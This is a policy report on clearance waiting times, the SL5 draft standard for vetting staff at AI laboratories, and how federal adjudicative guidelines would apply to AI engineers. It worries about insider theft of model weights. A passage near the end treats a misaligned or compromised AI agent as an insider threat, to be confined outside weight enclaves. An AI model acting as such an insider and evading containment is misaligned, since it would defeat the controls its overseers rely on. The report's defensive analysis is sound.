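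ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) reports that, under the old method, contractors waited 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret in the first quarter of fiscal 2026. Its *How Long Does It Take to Process a Security Clearance* (2025) gives totals for earlier quarters of 239 to 249 days for Top Secret and 140 to 168 for Secret. The later Top Secret figure of 243 days uses the new method, so it can't be compared directly with 227. If the new method raises the total by the same proportion as it raises the investigation time, 243 days would be about 199 under the old method, and the Top Secret wait would have fallen. By the same calculation, the Secret wait would have risen from 156 days to about 169. Nobody has published the figures needed to confirm these estimates.

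Waiting times have fallen, risen and fallen again since 2019. Top Secret clearances averaged 305 days in 2019 and 135 in the third quarter of 2020, according to ExecutiveGov. In the second quarter of fiscal 2025, the fastest 90 per cent took 206 days across the government, 92 days more than the goal at the time. According to the council's later figures, the fastest 90 per cent took 220 days in the last quarter of fiscal 2025 and 148 in the second quarter of fiscal 2026.

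### Conflicting and inaccurate statistics

The council has published different times for the same quarter using the same method. Its report for the second quarter of fiscal 2026 gave averages of 57 days for a Top Secret-level investigation and 44 for a Secret-level one, based on the fastest 90 per cent. Its next report gave 90 and 51 days for the same quarter, without explaining the change. The earlier report described the speed DCSA had reached "by the end of the quarter", so its figures may cover only the final weeks. Comparing the earlier 57 days with the third quarter's 67 would suggest that DCSA had slowed down, but the council's later series shows that it sped up from 90.

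Figures can also differ because they cover different cases. For the last quarter of fiscal 2025, the council reported 157 days for high-risk investigations by DCSA and 168 days for those by all agencies.

In her testimony, Czyz cited a December 2025 GAO report on the data that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence uses to oversee clearances. GAO found that more than 60 per cent of the fiscal 2024 data it reviewed was inaccurate or incomplete. It recommended ways to make the data more reliable, and the office neither explicitly agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations.

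The timeliness statistics were less reliable than the data as a whole. According to Jones's account of the same report, 36 of the 42 that GAO checked were wrong, a third of them by 20 per cent or more. GAO took the 42 from seven agencies in a single quarter and did not present the result as a government-wide error rate, although the council repeated it as 86 per cent of "agency timeliness data". One cause was a mistake in DCSA's calculations, which affected 95 per cent of clearances across the government and made the Defense Department appear to have met a goal for contractors that it had missed. Agencies told GAO that they had corrected the calculation for data from fiscal 2025 onwards, so the current figures are probably better. But GAO also found that the intelligence director's office had no process for checking the reliability of the data agencies send it.

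Applicants also wait longer than the official processing times. GAO found that these times were measured from when the applicant submitted the questionnaire, leaving out as many as 15 days spent completing or correcting it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence planned to include that time from fiscal 2026, but it is unclear whether the latest figures do.

### Clearing 1,000 AI staff

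If a frontier AI company with a sponsor put 1,000 employees forward for Top Secret clearances, it would add 0.7 per cent to DCSA's volume of initial investigations at that risk level, which was about 142,000 in the year to March 2026. That is less than three days' work. But at the current average of 243 days each, the applicants would wait about 666 person-years in total. They would also add a lot to adjudicators' work, since 1,000 cases is equal to a third of the Top Secret-level backlog in March 2026.

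The effect of that wait depends on what the clearance is for. Employees waiting to do classified work can continue the company's commercial research, so the company loses only their contribution to the government project. If the government required a clearance to handle model weights, the company would lose the same 666 person-years from its main research, unless existing staff could keep their access while they waited. That exception would leave the weights exposed to people the government had not yet checked.

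A company also could not submit all 1,000 names as a precaution, because contractors must limit their requests to the minimum number of employees they need and may not build up a "cache" of cleared staff. To cover a whole research department, the government would have to change this rule or vet people outside the contractor system.

Faster processing could reduce the wait considerably, as these calculations for 1,000 people show:

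| Assumption | Days each | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Current industry average | 243 | 666 |
| Adjudication meets its 15-day target | 132 | 362 |
| The whole process meets its 75-day target | 75 | 205 |
| Everyone transfers an existing clearance within the Defense Department | 2 | 5 |

The table omits interim eligibility because no agency publishes how long it takes to grant. The 24-day average for preliminary determinations is not a substitute, since those decisions let someone start a job but do not give a contractor's employee access to classified information. According to Jones, an applicant for interim eligibility (called temporary eligibility in the rules) must be a US citizen with no adverse information on file, and the eligibility normally lasts no more than a year. Each agency decides whether to give SCI access to someone with only an interim clearance. Anyone who loses interim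 eligibility has no right to appeal.

These limits are tolerable for an engineer who needs to start on an ordinary classified contract. Interim eligibility is much less useful against insider threats, because it gives people access before the interviews and detailed checks that might reveal a problem. Even the full investigation might miss a spy.

Priority handling would help most in adjudication, where files wait for someone to read them. It would help less with the investigation, since an investigator still has to find records and arrange interviews. Moving 1,000 people to the front of the queue would probably make other Top Secret applicants wait only two or three days longer for their investigations, though the effect on adjudication would be greater.

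Much of the wait at that last stage is for a decision that is almost always favourable. The director of the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals told NISPPAC that 98 per cent of applications and reinvestigations succeed. If AI staff did as well, 980 of the 1,000 would be waiting for an approval. DCSA already has a team closing new cases that raise no issues, and could use the same method for AI staff without giving them special treatment. AI staff with close ties abroad would be less likely to qualify.

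Transferring an existing clearance is by far the quickest route. When someone with a clearance moves to a new organisation at the same level or below, the new organisation can accept the earlier decision. According to the Performance Accountability Council and its later supplement, these transfers took an average of 40 days in the third quarter of fiscal 2019. By fiscal 2022 the average had fallen to one day, and it stayed there for sixteen quarters before rising to two days in the third quarter of fiscal 2026. The figures cover only transfers within the Defense Department. The intelligence agencies are still developing a system for sharing vetting records with one another, and the council cannot yet measure transfers across the rest of the government.

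Someone with a Top Secret clearance may also have to wait for an agency to approve and brief them for SCI. An Air Force pilot programme cut that wait by 60 to 80 per cent, and a Defense Department official told the committee that the programme had recovered about $100 million a year in lost working time. Contractors want the other services to copy it, but they said there had been no progress on the wider problem for more than a year.

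These figures explain why OpenAI asks for an active Top Secret clearance in several job advertisements for government work. A cleared engineer from a defence contractor could start within days, while an uncleared one might wait most of a year. This approach would not work for the researchers who train the models, because few of them are likely to have held a clearance.

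## The SL5 draft standard and the question of which roles need vetting

A company loses more while staff wait for clearances if more of them need one. The clearance rules do not help an AI company decide which staff do, because they tie every clearance to classified information. The SL5 draft standard, which security specialists published in March 2026, instead grades every job by how close it brings the holder to the company's most capable models.

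### Security Level 5 and its attacker

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) set out five security levels for AI developers, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and two specialists in insider threats. Nevo writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that a company at the second level can resist skilled opportunists but not criminal syndicates or its own insiders. A company at the top level, Security Level 5 (SL5), should be able to withstand the most capable states. RAND concluded that nobody could yet protect a model connected to the internet from such states, and that the missing measures might take five years to develop.

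The SL5 Task Force, which began in March 2025, wrote the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, hosts the task force and describes it in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. About 100 people from AI companies, government and data centre firms work on the technical side, and a separate group of industry security leaders advises them. The draft's acknowledgements include the heads of security at OpenAI and the cloud company Fluidstack, Anthropic's deputy head of security, and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency, with a note that they do not necessarily endorse all of it. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to implement it within six months of deciding to.

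The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people, expertise years ahead of anything public, a budget of up to $1 billion, and infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades. Such an attacker could go through staff instead of breaking in over a network. Nevo's list of ways to reach an AI system includes bribing or extorting employees and placing a candidate in a job. Anthropic wrote in its stock-market listing filing that people using false identities had already applied to work there, according to *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026).

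### Five sensitivity levels

Under the draft, a company keeps its most sensitive models in Weight Enclaves, isolated networks that each occupy a single site. The enclaves sit inside a larger network, cut off from the internet, where staff develop and test models. All machines in the enclaves and the larger network must be in Red Zones, hardened areas that follow some of the government's rules for rooms holding SCI.

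Under the draft standard, a company assigns each job one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for weight custodians, who handle the model weights. The level depends on the job's access to sensitive models and the systems that protect them, and the company reviews it every year. The draft describes the main differences between the levels, and a separate framework document defines them in full.

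| Level | Vetting and monitoring | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Disclosure form, baseline checks, periodic criminal-record checks and account audits | Nondisclosure agreement, acknowledgement of monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Disclosure form, periodic criminal-record checks and account audits | As SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form, closer monitoring | Also reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
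| SenL-4 | Also interviews with the employee and referees | Also accepting dual authorisation, giving notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | Same interviews, intensive monitoring of work on restricted systems | Also special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving |

The disclosure form is a "Private SF-86", named after the long questionnaire that applicants for federal clearances complete. The company can check the answers only against records that a private employer may lawfully see. It rescreens everyone at intervals that shorten from 18 months at SenL-1 to 13 months at SenL-5, and when they move to a higher level or monitoring raises a concern about them. The old federal reinvestigations were much less frequent.

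Any operation on the weights needs the approval of two people, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian, and the company enforces this technically, for example by splitting a cryptographic key between them. Only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone unescorted. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and vendors, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout, and the company logs what they do. Two authorised people must be present in the zone at all times, much as at nuclear weapons sites.

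The two-person rule limits the damage a spy can do if vetting misses them. If one of 25 custodians is a spy, every pair includes at least one honest person. If two are spies, only one of the 300 possible pairs consists of both, so the attacker would also have to influence who works with whom. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose catalogue of security controls the draft builds on, suggests rotating these duties to make collusion harder. The rule is weaker against a spy who can fool an honest partner, for example by hiding a harmful change in a request that looks routine.

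### Whether a company can vet well enough

The task force doubts that companies can vet people well enough on their own to stop this attacker. It calls private vetting "inherently limited" and lists the problem first among the draft's three main open questions. It justifies the two-person rule partly on the grounds that such vetting may fail against a sophisticated adversary.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard*, give 4 June as the date of the latest update. The updated web text of the screening rules, the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, names two ways to vet people at the highest levels:

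- **Government partnership.** Federal agencies investigate and adjudicate under their existing powers, and their own reinvestigation rules replace the 13- to 18-month intervals. The task force thinks this gives the strongest assurance, but it needs a willing government and perhaps a new law. The White House's June memorandum may provide an opening.
- **Industry vetting.** Companies use the sensitivity levels, which they can adopt without the government, although information from the government would help them greatly.

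The main difference is that a federal investigator can ask whether an intelligence agency already knows of a candidate, while a company ordinarily cannot. This matters for SL5 because a foreign state would probably choose an agent with no criminal record and good references. But government vetting would not remove the problem. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate insider risk and that foreign agents are especially hard to catch.

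In an appendix to the draft, the task force leaves open how to screen non-US citizens and staff in foreign offices to an equivalent standard, and whether the privacy laws of California and Illinois allow companies to carry out the monitoring. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based in California, so the privacy question could affect most of the people the standard is for. The task force also asks whether a secure area offers real assurance when the company's own chief security officer certifies it.

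AI companies have begun to separate staff by access. According to Constantin, summarising a Financial Times report, OpenAI has walled off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for roles that monitor its own staff, and says it vets personnel strictly. These reports reveal little about how deeply any company vets a particular role.

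### Grading jobs by access or by damage

Federal agencies decide how deeply to investigate someone based on the damage they could do in the job. According to NIST's summary of the Position Designation System, which the SL5 draft reproduces, officials assess how much misconduct by the jobholder could damage the efficiency or integrity of the service, which sets the job's risk level. They also assess whether the jobholder could materially harm national security, and how badly, which sets its sensitivity level.

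The SL5 draft grades jobs by access instead. Access is easier to establish, because a company can check much of it in its own permission lists, but grading by access can miss people who could do serious harm in other ways. Someone who tests whether an unreleased model can help make a biological weapon may be unable to copy the weights, yet could pass on the most dangerous answers. A chief executive may have no access to the weights either, but could order the security team to relax a rule.

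Earlier recommendations mixed the two approaches. RAND advised companies to move all copies of the weights to a limited number of monitored systems, reduce the number of people with access and set up insider threat programmes. It judged that companies could carry out most of its urgent recommendations within about a year if they prioritised them. Nevo wants the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American infrastructure, to develop screening for AI staff with DCSA. This might require exceptions to employment law, for which Nevo cites the nuclear regulator's rules as a precedent. Nevo also suggests faster clearances for key staff who need classified warnings, and possibly special protection for anyone who could single-handedly undermine the security of an important system. Because this last group is defined by the damage its members could do, it might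 include an executive with no access to the weights.

These recommendations are not independent of one another, because Nevo is first author on the RAND report and a senior author on the expert survey by Gekker and colleagues.

### An invented laboratory of 3,000 people

The laboratory in this example and all its staff numbers are invented. "Deep vetting" means SenL-4 or SenL-5, the levels at which the company interviews employees and their referees. The second column gives the level of most people in each role if the company protects only its weights.

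| Role | Usual level | People | Deep vetting, weights only | Deep vetting, weights and algorithmic secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight custodians | SenL-5 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Cluster administrators | SenL-3 | 120 | 40 | 120 |
| Security engineers | SenL-3 | 130 | 30 | 60 |
| Pretraining researchers | SenL-3 | 300 | 30 | 300 |
| Interpretability staff | SenL-4 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluators | SenL-3 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
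| Executives | SenL-2 | 40 | 5 | 20 |
| Contractors | SenL-1 | 400 | 10 | 40 |
| Office staff, including sales and legal | SenL-1 | 1,860 | 0 | 30 |
| **Total** | | **3,000** | **215** | **670** |

If only access to the weights requires deep vetting, the company has to vet 7 per cent of its people this way. Cluster administrators, who run the computers that train the models, need it if they look after the enclaves, as do the contractors who repair machines there. Interpretability staff study how a model works internally, so their code has to read the weights. Most pretraining researchers, who work on the first and largest stage of training, can test their ideas on smaller models, and only 30 of them run the final training.

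The proportion rises to 22 per cent if algorithmic secrets count as well. Pretraining researchers account for 270 of the 455 extra people because they invent the methods the company wants to keep secret. The other cluster administrators join them because they can read the researchers' files. The evaluators are on neither list because they query the model through an interface and do not need to know how the company trained it. A federal-style damage test would probably add all 50 evaluators, raising the two totals to 265 and 720.

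The escort rule could greatly increase the number of people who need SenL-5. The closed network would be used by 545 cluster administrators, pretraining researchers, interpretability staff and evaluators. If only the 25 custodians held SenL-5, each would have to escort about 22 colleagues all day. The laboratory could avoid this by raising everyone on the network to SenL-5, but the top level would then grow from 25 people to 570. The June text on screening refers only to unescorted access to Weight Enclaves. If the task force also limited the escort rule to those enclaves, most of the problem would disappear.

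The choice of list also affects how long staff would wait for government vetting and how many checks a company would have to repeat if it did the vetting itself. Contractors' staff now wait an average of 243 days for a Top Secret clearance. At that rate, the people on the narrow list would wait about 143 person-years in total, and those on the broad list about 446. If the company vetted them itself and rescreened them every 13 months, it would repeat about 200 deep checks a year under the narrow list and 620 under the broad one.

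### Narrow or broad coverage

Algorithmic secrets are much harder to contain than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), lists 44 ways of stealing them and notes that a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal one. The SL5 draft limits how much data can leave an enclave, which makes it impractical to take terabytes of weights but doesn't stop someone leaving with an idea in their head. RAND gave a similar reason in 2024 for concentrating on weights: an engineer can memorise a model's architecture, and many more people need to know it.

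Stolen weights are more useful to most thieves than stolen training methods, though. RAND points out that someone with the weights needs only the architecture, which they may be able to infer, and enough computing power to run the model. Someone with a stolen training method still needs the data and computing power to use it. This is a good argument for narrow coverage when the threat is criminals, but a poor one for the attacker SL5 assumes, since a leading state could probably supply both the data and the computing power.

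The draft is ambiguous about which roles it covers. Its assets to protect include research and software that could help an adversary build comparable models, which favours the broad list of roles. But it bases sensitivity levels on access to the most sensitive models and to security systems, which favours the narrow one. The task force would have to choose between the two lists before a company could work out how many people to vet.

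Broad coverage would burden researchers most. In the invented laboratory, 270 more of them would have to give notice of their travel and be interviewed about their character. A rival without these rules could recruit them more easily, and Nevo warns that a company that invests heavily in security while its competitors do not puts itself at a disadvantage. A common rule for all companies would reduce that problem, but RAND cautions in its study of governance approaches that very strict requirements could shut out small firms. In a start-up with 100 employees, nearly everyone may know the important methods, so a narrow list of roles to vet would hardly be possible.

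Morale affects security. According to NIST, conflicts with colleagues and continuing resentment often precede some kinds of insider crime. NIST suggests using personnel records to direct monitoring, but warns that this raises privacy concerns. Closely monitoring several hundred researchers could cause some of the resentment it is meant to detect.

Compartments offer a compromise. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend limiting where complete insights are kept and who needs to know them. If only 100 of the invented laboratory's pretraining researchers worked on the methods most worth protecting, the broad list would shrink from 670 people to 470. But researchers would lose some of the open discussion that helps them find new methods, and at the two highest levels of protection the company might have to restrict remote work, travel and communication. The RAND framework leaves each organisation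 to decide which insights justify these measures. For a company worried about states, compartments still look better than vetting all 670 people deeply, because they reduce what each spy can learn as well as the number of people to check.

No version of the list covers AI agents, which can't be vetted by interviewing referees or checking foreign contacts. The main use case in the SL5 draft is a company close to automating its AI research, where models write and run experiments. As agents do more of the work, they will account for a growing share of activity on the network. The task force counts a misaligned or compromised model as a distinct form of insider threat, but has deferred measures specific to that threat to a later version. For now it relies on protections that also work against people, such as running the agents' experiments in confined environments outside the enclaves. The experts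 whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked rules on what AI agents may do third in importance among AI security measures, well above personnel vetting.

The draft only partly covers outside vendors. It extends the sensitivity levels to external developers who work on critical components and requires escorts for visiting vendors. It also requires companies to pass security requirements down through their suppliers' contracts and to test a sample of AI chips before accepting them. But an AI company cannot interview everyone who designs or makes its chips, and the draft warns that an attacker who modifies a chip during manufacture can install a backdoor that bypasses every other protection.

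## The federal adjudicative guidelines applied to a technology worker

If the government vetted an AI company's staff, an adjudicator would have to decide whether to trust each person. American adjudicators make clearance decisions using the thirteen guidelines in Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4), *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines*. The Director of National Intelligence issued the directive, which took effect in June 2017 and applies equally to federal employees, soldiers and contractors' staff. Officials wrote the guidelines mainly to protect government secrets, and some fit the risk of someone stealing model weights much better than others.

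### How an adjudicator decides

Each guideline explains a concern, then lists conditions that could disqualify someone and conditions that could mitigate the concern. The table gives an example of each.

| Guideline | Could disqualify | Could mitigate |
|---|---|---|
| A. Allegiance | Supporting sabotage or espionage against the United States | Brief involvement out of academic interest |
| B. Foreign influence | Ties abroad that expose the person to pressure | Casual, infrequent contact |
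| C. Foreign preference | Serving another country against US interests | Dual citizenship from birth, with no sign of preference |
| D. Sexual behaviour | Conduct that exposes the person to coercion | Private, consensual and discreet conduct |
| E. Personal conduct | Lying on the form | Correcting the lie before anyone raises it |
| F. Finances | Unpaid debts or taxes, unexplained wealth | Illness or job loss caused the debt |
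| G. Alcohol | Drink-driving | Treatment and a lasting change in drinking |
| H. Drugs | Illegal use | Infrequent use long ago |
| I. Psychological conditions | A condition that may impair judgement | Treatment that controls it |
| J. Criminal conduct | Evidence of a crime, even without a charge | Rehabilitation |
| K. Handling protected information | Disclosing it to unauthorised people | Poor training or unclear instructions |
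| L. Outside activities | Working for a foreign organisation | Stopping when told of a conflict |
| M. Use of information technology | Entering a system without permission | Minor misuse purely for efficiency |

Under what SEAD 4 calls the whole-person concept, the adjudicator weighs all the reliable information in the file, good and bad, rather than adding up points. The adjudicator considers how serious and recent the conduct was, the person's age and motive at the time, whether the person has changed, and whether someone could use the conduct to put pressure on them. One serious problem or a pattern of small ones can be enough for a refusal.

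The adjudicator may approve someone only if doing so is "clearly consistent" with the country's interests. The adjudicator must resolve any doubt in favour of national security, so the applicant loses in a close case.

Adjudicators can approve someone while warning them about future conduct. If they can only partly resolve a concern, they can attach conditions such as extra monitoring or regular financial statements. An agency can waive a serious problem when the benefit of clearing the person clearly outweighs the risk, which might help an engineer with rare skills.

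### Cannabis and other drugs

The Bond Amendment, which Congress passed in 2008, forbids agencies to grant or renew eligibility for anyone who currently uses a controlled substance unlawfully. This is the only bar in SEAD 4 that agencies cannot waive, and the one a Californian engineer is most likely to meet. It applies at every clearance level, so an engineer who smokes cannabis at weekends cannot get even a Confidential clearance. The amendment's other disqualifications, such as having served at least a year in prison, apply only to SCI and similarly restricted programmes, and agencies can waive them. An engineer who served two years for fraud could therefore, in principle, get access to SCI.

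State law does not change this, but past cannabis use is treated more leniently. Government Executive (2022) reported that the Director of National Intelligence, Avril Haines, clarified the policy in a December 2021 memorandum, partly in response to changing state laws. Under the memorandum, past recreational use was relevant to a decision but did not settle it. Haines also encouraged agencies to tell applicants to stop using cannabis once they had signed the questionnaire, and warned that knowingly investing in a cannabis business could count against them. In 2022 the Department of Defense board that hears appeals over contractors' clearances quoted the memorandum in a case that a judge had decided before Haines issued it.

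SEAD 4 sets no minimum period of abstinence. It gives credit to people who admit their drug use, keep away from the people and places connected with it, and sign a statement that they will lose their eligibility if they use drugs again. *Frequently Asked Questions and Common Misperceptions*, another part of RAND's guide for applicants, says that some agencies may require longer abstinence than others (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026).

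In April 2026 the Justice Department (2026) moved some cannabis from Schedule I, the most restricted class of drugs, to Schedule III. The change covers only products that the Food and Drug Administration has approved or that fall under a state medical licence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana* (2026). The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Any Re-Leaf for Security Clearance Holders and Applicants* (2026) concludes that the change has no practical effect on clearances because Guideline H covers drugs in all five schedules.

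The firm slightly overstates what that argument proves. Many people take Schedule III drugs lawfully on prescription, and Guideline H is aimed at illegal use, misuse and impairment. A patient whose cannabis use was lawful under federal law would have a reasonable case. But until the government changes its guidelines, the safe course is still to follow the firm's advice that applicants and clearance holders may not use medical cannabis.

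The government is also considering moving all cannabis to Schedule III. *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* (Angell, 2026) reported in November that the two sides were waiting for a judge's decision. Rescheduling would help recreational users little, since taking a Schedule III drug without a prescription is also illegal.

Angell (2026) reported in *People Couldn't Be Denied Federal Jobs Or Security Clearances* that a bill Representatives Jamin Raskin and Zachary Nunn introduced in September would stop agencies from refusing clearances because of past cannabis use. People who still use cannabis, even only on weekends, would presumably have to stop.

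### Shares, cryptocurrency and debt

Guideline F concerns people who might sell secrets because they need money, and people who may already have sold some. Engineers at successful AI companies are less likely than most applicants to be in financial distress, but their finances can be complicated.

Start-up employees often hold much of their wealth in shares they cannot yet sell. Exercising share options can create a tax bill on a paper gain, and if the company then fails, the employee may owe tax on money they never received. SEAD 4 treats a debt more leniently if its cause was largely beyond the person's control, such as a business downturn, and the person acted responsibly. An employee who agreed a payment plan with the tax authority and kept to it would have a good case for leniency.

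Sudden, unexplained wealth can also raise a concern. An engineer who sold shares can show the records of the sale, and wealth from a legal source is a mitigating condition. This part of the guideline is less useful at an AI company than at a government agency, because a spy's new wealth would not stand out when hundreds of employees may become rich at once.

SEAD 4 does not mention cryptocurrency, so its general rules on finances apply. In the United States, profit from selling a coin is taxable, and an engineer who failed to declare it could face the same questions as anyone else with unpaid taxes. Large transfers with no clear origin could look like unexplained wealth. SEAD 4 also lists borrowing money to gamble as a concern, and an adjudicator might take a similar view of someone who had borrowed heavily to trade coins.

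According to Walsh and colleagues, student loans and mortgages repaid on time generally raise no concern, and a single overdue account is unlikely to. However, an applicant may have to answer for debts shared with a partner.

### Side projects

Guideline L covers outside work, paid or voluntary, that could conflict with a person's security duties. It lists work for a foreign government, any foreign person or organisation, or a representative of a foreign interest. It also lists work for any organisation, including an American one, that analyses or publishes material on intelligence, defence, foreign affairs or "protected technology".

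Taken literally, the guideline on outside activities covers much of what AI researchers do in their spare time. It applies to someone who maintains open-source software for a foundation in Europe, because that is volunteering for a foreign organisation, and to someone who writes about AI and warfare for a think tank in Washington. Neither activity is forbidden, but the person should report it when the rules require, let the security office decide whether there is a conflict, and stop if there is one.

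Guideline L does not fully cover the outside work that AI companies might most want it to. An engineer who secretly advised a rival American AI company would pose a serious risk to their employer, but Guideline L would apply only if the rival's work counted as publishing or analysing protected technology. Guideline E would probably apply instead, since it covers breaking a written commitment that an employer made a condition of the job.

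### Misuse of computers and company information

Guidelines K and M are the most relevant to the theft of model weights. Guideline K concerns the handling of protected information, which under SEAD 4 includes proprietary information as well as government secrets. Guideline M covers entering a system without permission, using one system to break into another, and downloading proprietary information to an unauthorised device.

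The adjudicative guidelines are broader than the contractor rules on insider threat. If an engineer copied a previous employer's source code, an adjudicator can hold it against them even if the government never owned or classified the code.

Software staff may have broken rules on computer use without thinking of themselves as thieves, for example by sending work files to a personal laptop to finish them at home, or by exploring a university's network as a student. SEAD 4 allows for minor misuse that served only to get work done, honest mistakes that the person promptly reported, and conduct long ago. Misuse that continued after a manager's warning is much harder to excuse.

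The rules are awkward for someone who leaked company documents to warn the public about a dangerous product. Disclosing protected information to the media is a disqualifying condition under Guideline K, and SEAD 4 includes no exception for leaks made on principle. The adjudicator must consider the person's motive, but might reasonably conclude that they would leak again.

### Candour on the form

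The system depends on applicants telling the truth because much of the evidence against them comes from their own answers. SEAD 4 says that refusing to answer an investigator truthfully will normally lead to denial of clearance, which is stronger language than it uses for debt or past drug use. An applicant who has left something off the questionnaire can repair the damage by correcting it promptly, before anyone confronts them. It also helps if the omission followed advice from a lawyer or security adviser and the applicant cooperated fully once they learned the information was required.

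Walsh and colleagues advise applicants to answer every question, even those that seem irrelevant to the job, and to explain anything they cannot find out. They add that the government expects people to use their own words, so applicants who are unsure should ask a security officer instead of an AI tool. Engineers who use such tools for most of their writing may find this unfamiliar, and a detail invented by the tool could look like a lie.

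### An invented applicant

Suppose that an AI company's engineer, aged 29, needs a Top Secret clearance for a government project. The engineer and the details are invented.

| What the engineer did | Guideline | Points in the engineer's favour |
|---|---|---|
| Used cannabis monthly until eight months ago, as state law allowed | H | Has stopped and will sign a promise to abstain |
| Failed to declare $30,000 of cryptocurrency profits | F | Later corrected the tax return and paid |
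| Kept a copy of a former employer's code on a personal laptop | K and M | Deleted it four years ago and has not done it again |
| Maintains open-source software for a German foundation, unpaid | L | Will stop if the security office objects |

None of these facts would necessarily lead to a refusal by itself. But Guideline E lets an adjudicator combine problems that would not be enough under any other guideline, and three of them show an engineer ignoring rules. Under SEAD 4, a cautious agency could correctly refuse the clearance, and a less cautious one could correctly grant it, perhaps with a warning.

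The engineer's honesty could decide the case. If they disclosed everything, the adjudicator would see someone who had made mistakes in their twenties and corrected most of them without prompting. If they left out the copied code and a former manager told the investigator about it, the adjudicator would also have to weigh a recent lie, and would probably deny the clearance.

### Refusals and appeals

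The industry committee heard that 98 per cent of contractors' cases succeed. At that rate, about 4 of the 215 people on the hypothetical laboratory's narrow list for deep vetting would fail, or about 13 of the 670 on its broad list.

The true number would probably be higher. Contractors choose whom to put forward, and people who expect a refusal can take a different job. That selection would not have happened if the government suddenly required vetting for everyone who already worked with an AI company's weights. Some of these employees would be regular cannabis users, and many would have family abroad.

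SEAD 4 requires agencies to record how many people the Bond Amendment disqualifies, broken down by type. The government should therefore be able to estimate how often cannabis and other drugs lead to refusals, which would be useful to know before extending the same rules to AI companies.

Anyone denied a clearance is entitled to at least the protections of Executive Order 12968, which include a written explanation, a chance to reply and an appeal. Contractors' employees get a fuller process under the Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992), a directive since updated with the 2017 guidelines. They receive a statement of reasons, answer each allegation and can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. Either side can then appeal to the Appeal Board.

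The Department of Defense's Appeal Board reviews the judge's decision for errors. In the 2022 decision that quoted the cannabis memorandum, it said these include failing to consider an important aspect of the case and giving an explanation that contradicts the evidence. The board would not overturn a decision merely because it would have weighed the same facts differently. An engineer who loses a close case before the judge is therefore unlikely to win on appeal, and SEAD 4 creates no right to go to court.

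An engineer who is refused a clearance for a defence project stays on commercial work. If access to model weights also required a clearance, a refusal could end the engineer's career at the leading AI companies. The government would then have a strong reason to offer AI staff at least the protections that contractors' employees have.

### People who never apply

Refusal figures leave out people whom the rules deterred from applying. Walsh and colleagues' RAND guide is based on interviews with people involved in vetting and on listening sessions with industry. It corrects several beliefs that could deter a good applicant, including that people lose their clearances for having therapy, that bankruptcy disqualifies them and that the government keeps a blacklist of countries. SEAD 4 forbids adjudicators to hold mental health counselling, by itself, against anyone. The guide does not estimate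 how many people hold these beliefs or have been deterred by them, so it is only weak evidence of deterrence.

Better information could correct those mistakes, but it would not help people whom the rules really do exclude, such as a researcher who wants to keep using cannabis. That researcher can now work on commercial models without giving it up, but would lose that choice if the government applied clearance rules to everyone with access to the weights. This could affect recruitment more than it affects today's contractors, who mostly chose their work knowing the conditions.

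### Which guidelines fit the theft of weights

Someone who steals model weights needs access, a motive and a willingness to break rules. Guidelines K and M cover whether a person has already mishandled information or broken into a computer system. Guideline F covers money as a motive, and the guidelines on allegiance and foreign influence cover loyalty to another state. Guideline E supports the others because an adjudicator can't assess them without honest answers.

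An employee might release a model's weights because they believe that no company should control such technology. If that person had a clean record, paid their taxes and felt loyal to the United States, little in the thirteen guidelines would raise a concern. Asking staff about such beliefs would be intrusive and might punish honest critics, so technical controls, such as requiring two people to approve any copying of the weights, are better protection.

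Other guidelines are less closely related to theft. Alcohol, sexual behaviour and minor offences may reveal poor judgement or expose someone to blackmail, but most people with such problems never steal anything. The cannabis rule is the hardest to justify because it bars all current users.

Government Executive gives three reasons for treating drug use as a security concern: users may disclose secrets while intoxicated, take other risks when sober, or become dependent. All three could also apply to alcohol, yet under SEAD 4 adjudicators judge drinkers by how much they drink and what happens as a result. Cannabis is treated differently because it is illegal under federal law.

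A better argument for the guidelines is that people who ignore the federal ban on cannabis because they find it pointless may also ignore security rules they find pointless. AI companies that protect their model weights properly will have many tedious rules. This argument is strong against someone who keeps using cannabis after promising to stop, but weaker against someone who has openly followed state law and made no such promise.

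Even though the guidelines resolve doubt in favour of national security, the government still needs evidence of how much each criterion raises the risk of clearing someone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that clearing a thief would do 10,000 times as much harm as wrongly refusing an honest engineer. The government should then refuse anyone whose chance of being a thief is above roughly 1 in 10,000. If one engineer in 100,000 would steal the weights, and cannabis users were twice as likely to do so as other engineers, a user's chance would be about 1 in 50,000, and the government should still approve them.

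Defenders of SEAD 4 can also point out that few people fail, and that an AI company would lose little by accepting a system that agencies already know how to run. This is a fair argument for using SEAD 4 on classified projects, but it is less persuasive for commercial staff, who have not agreed to these conditions and might fail at a higher rate.

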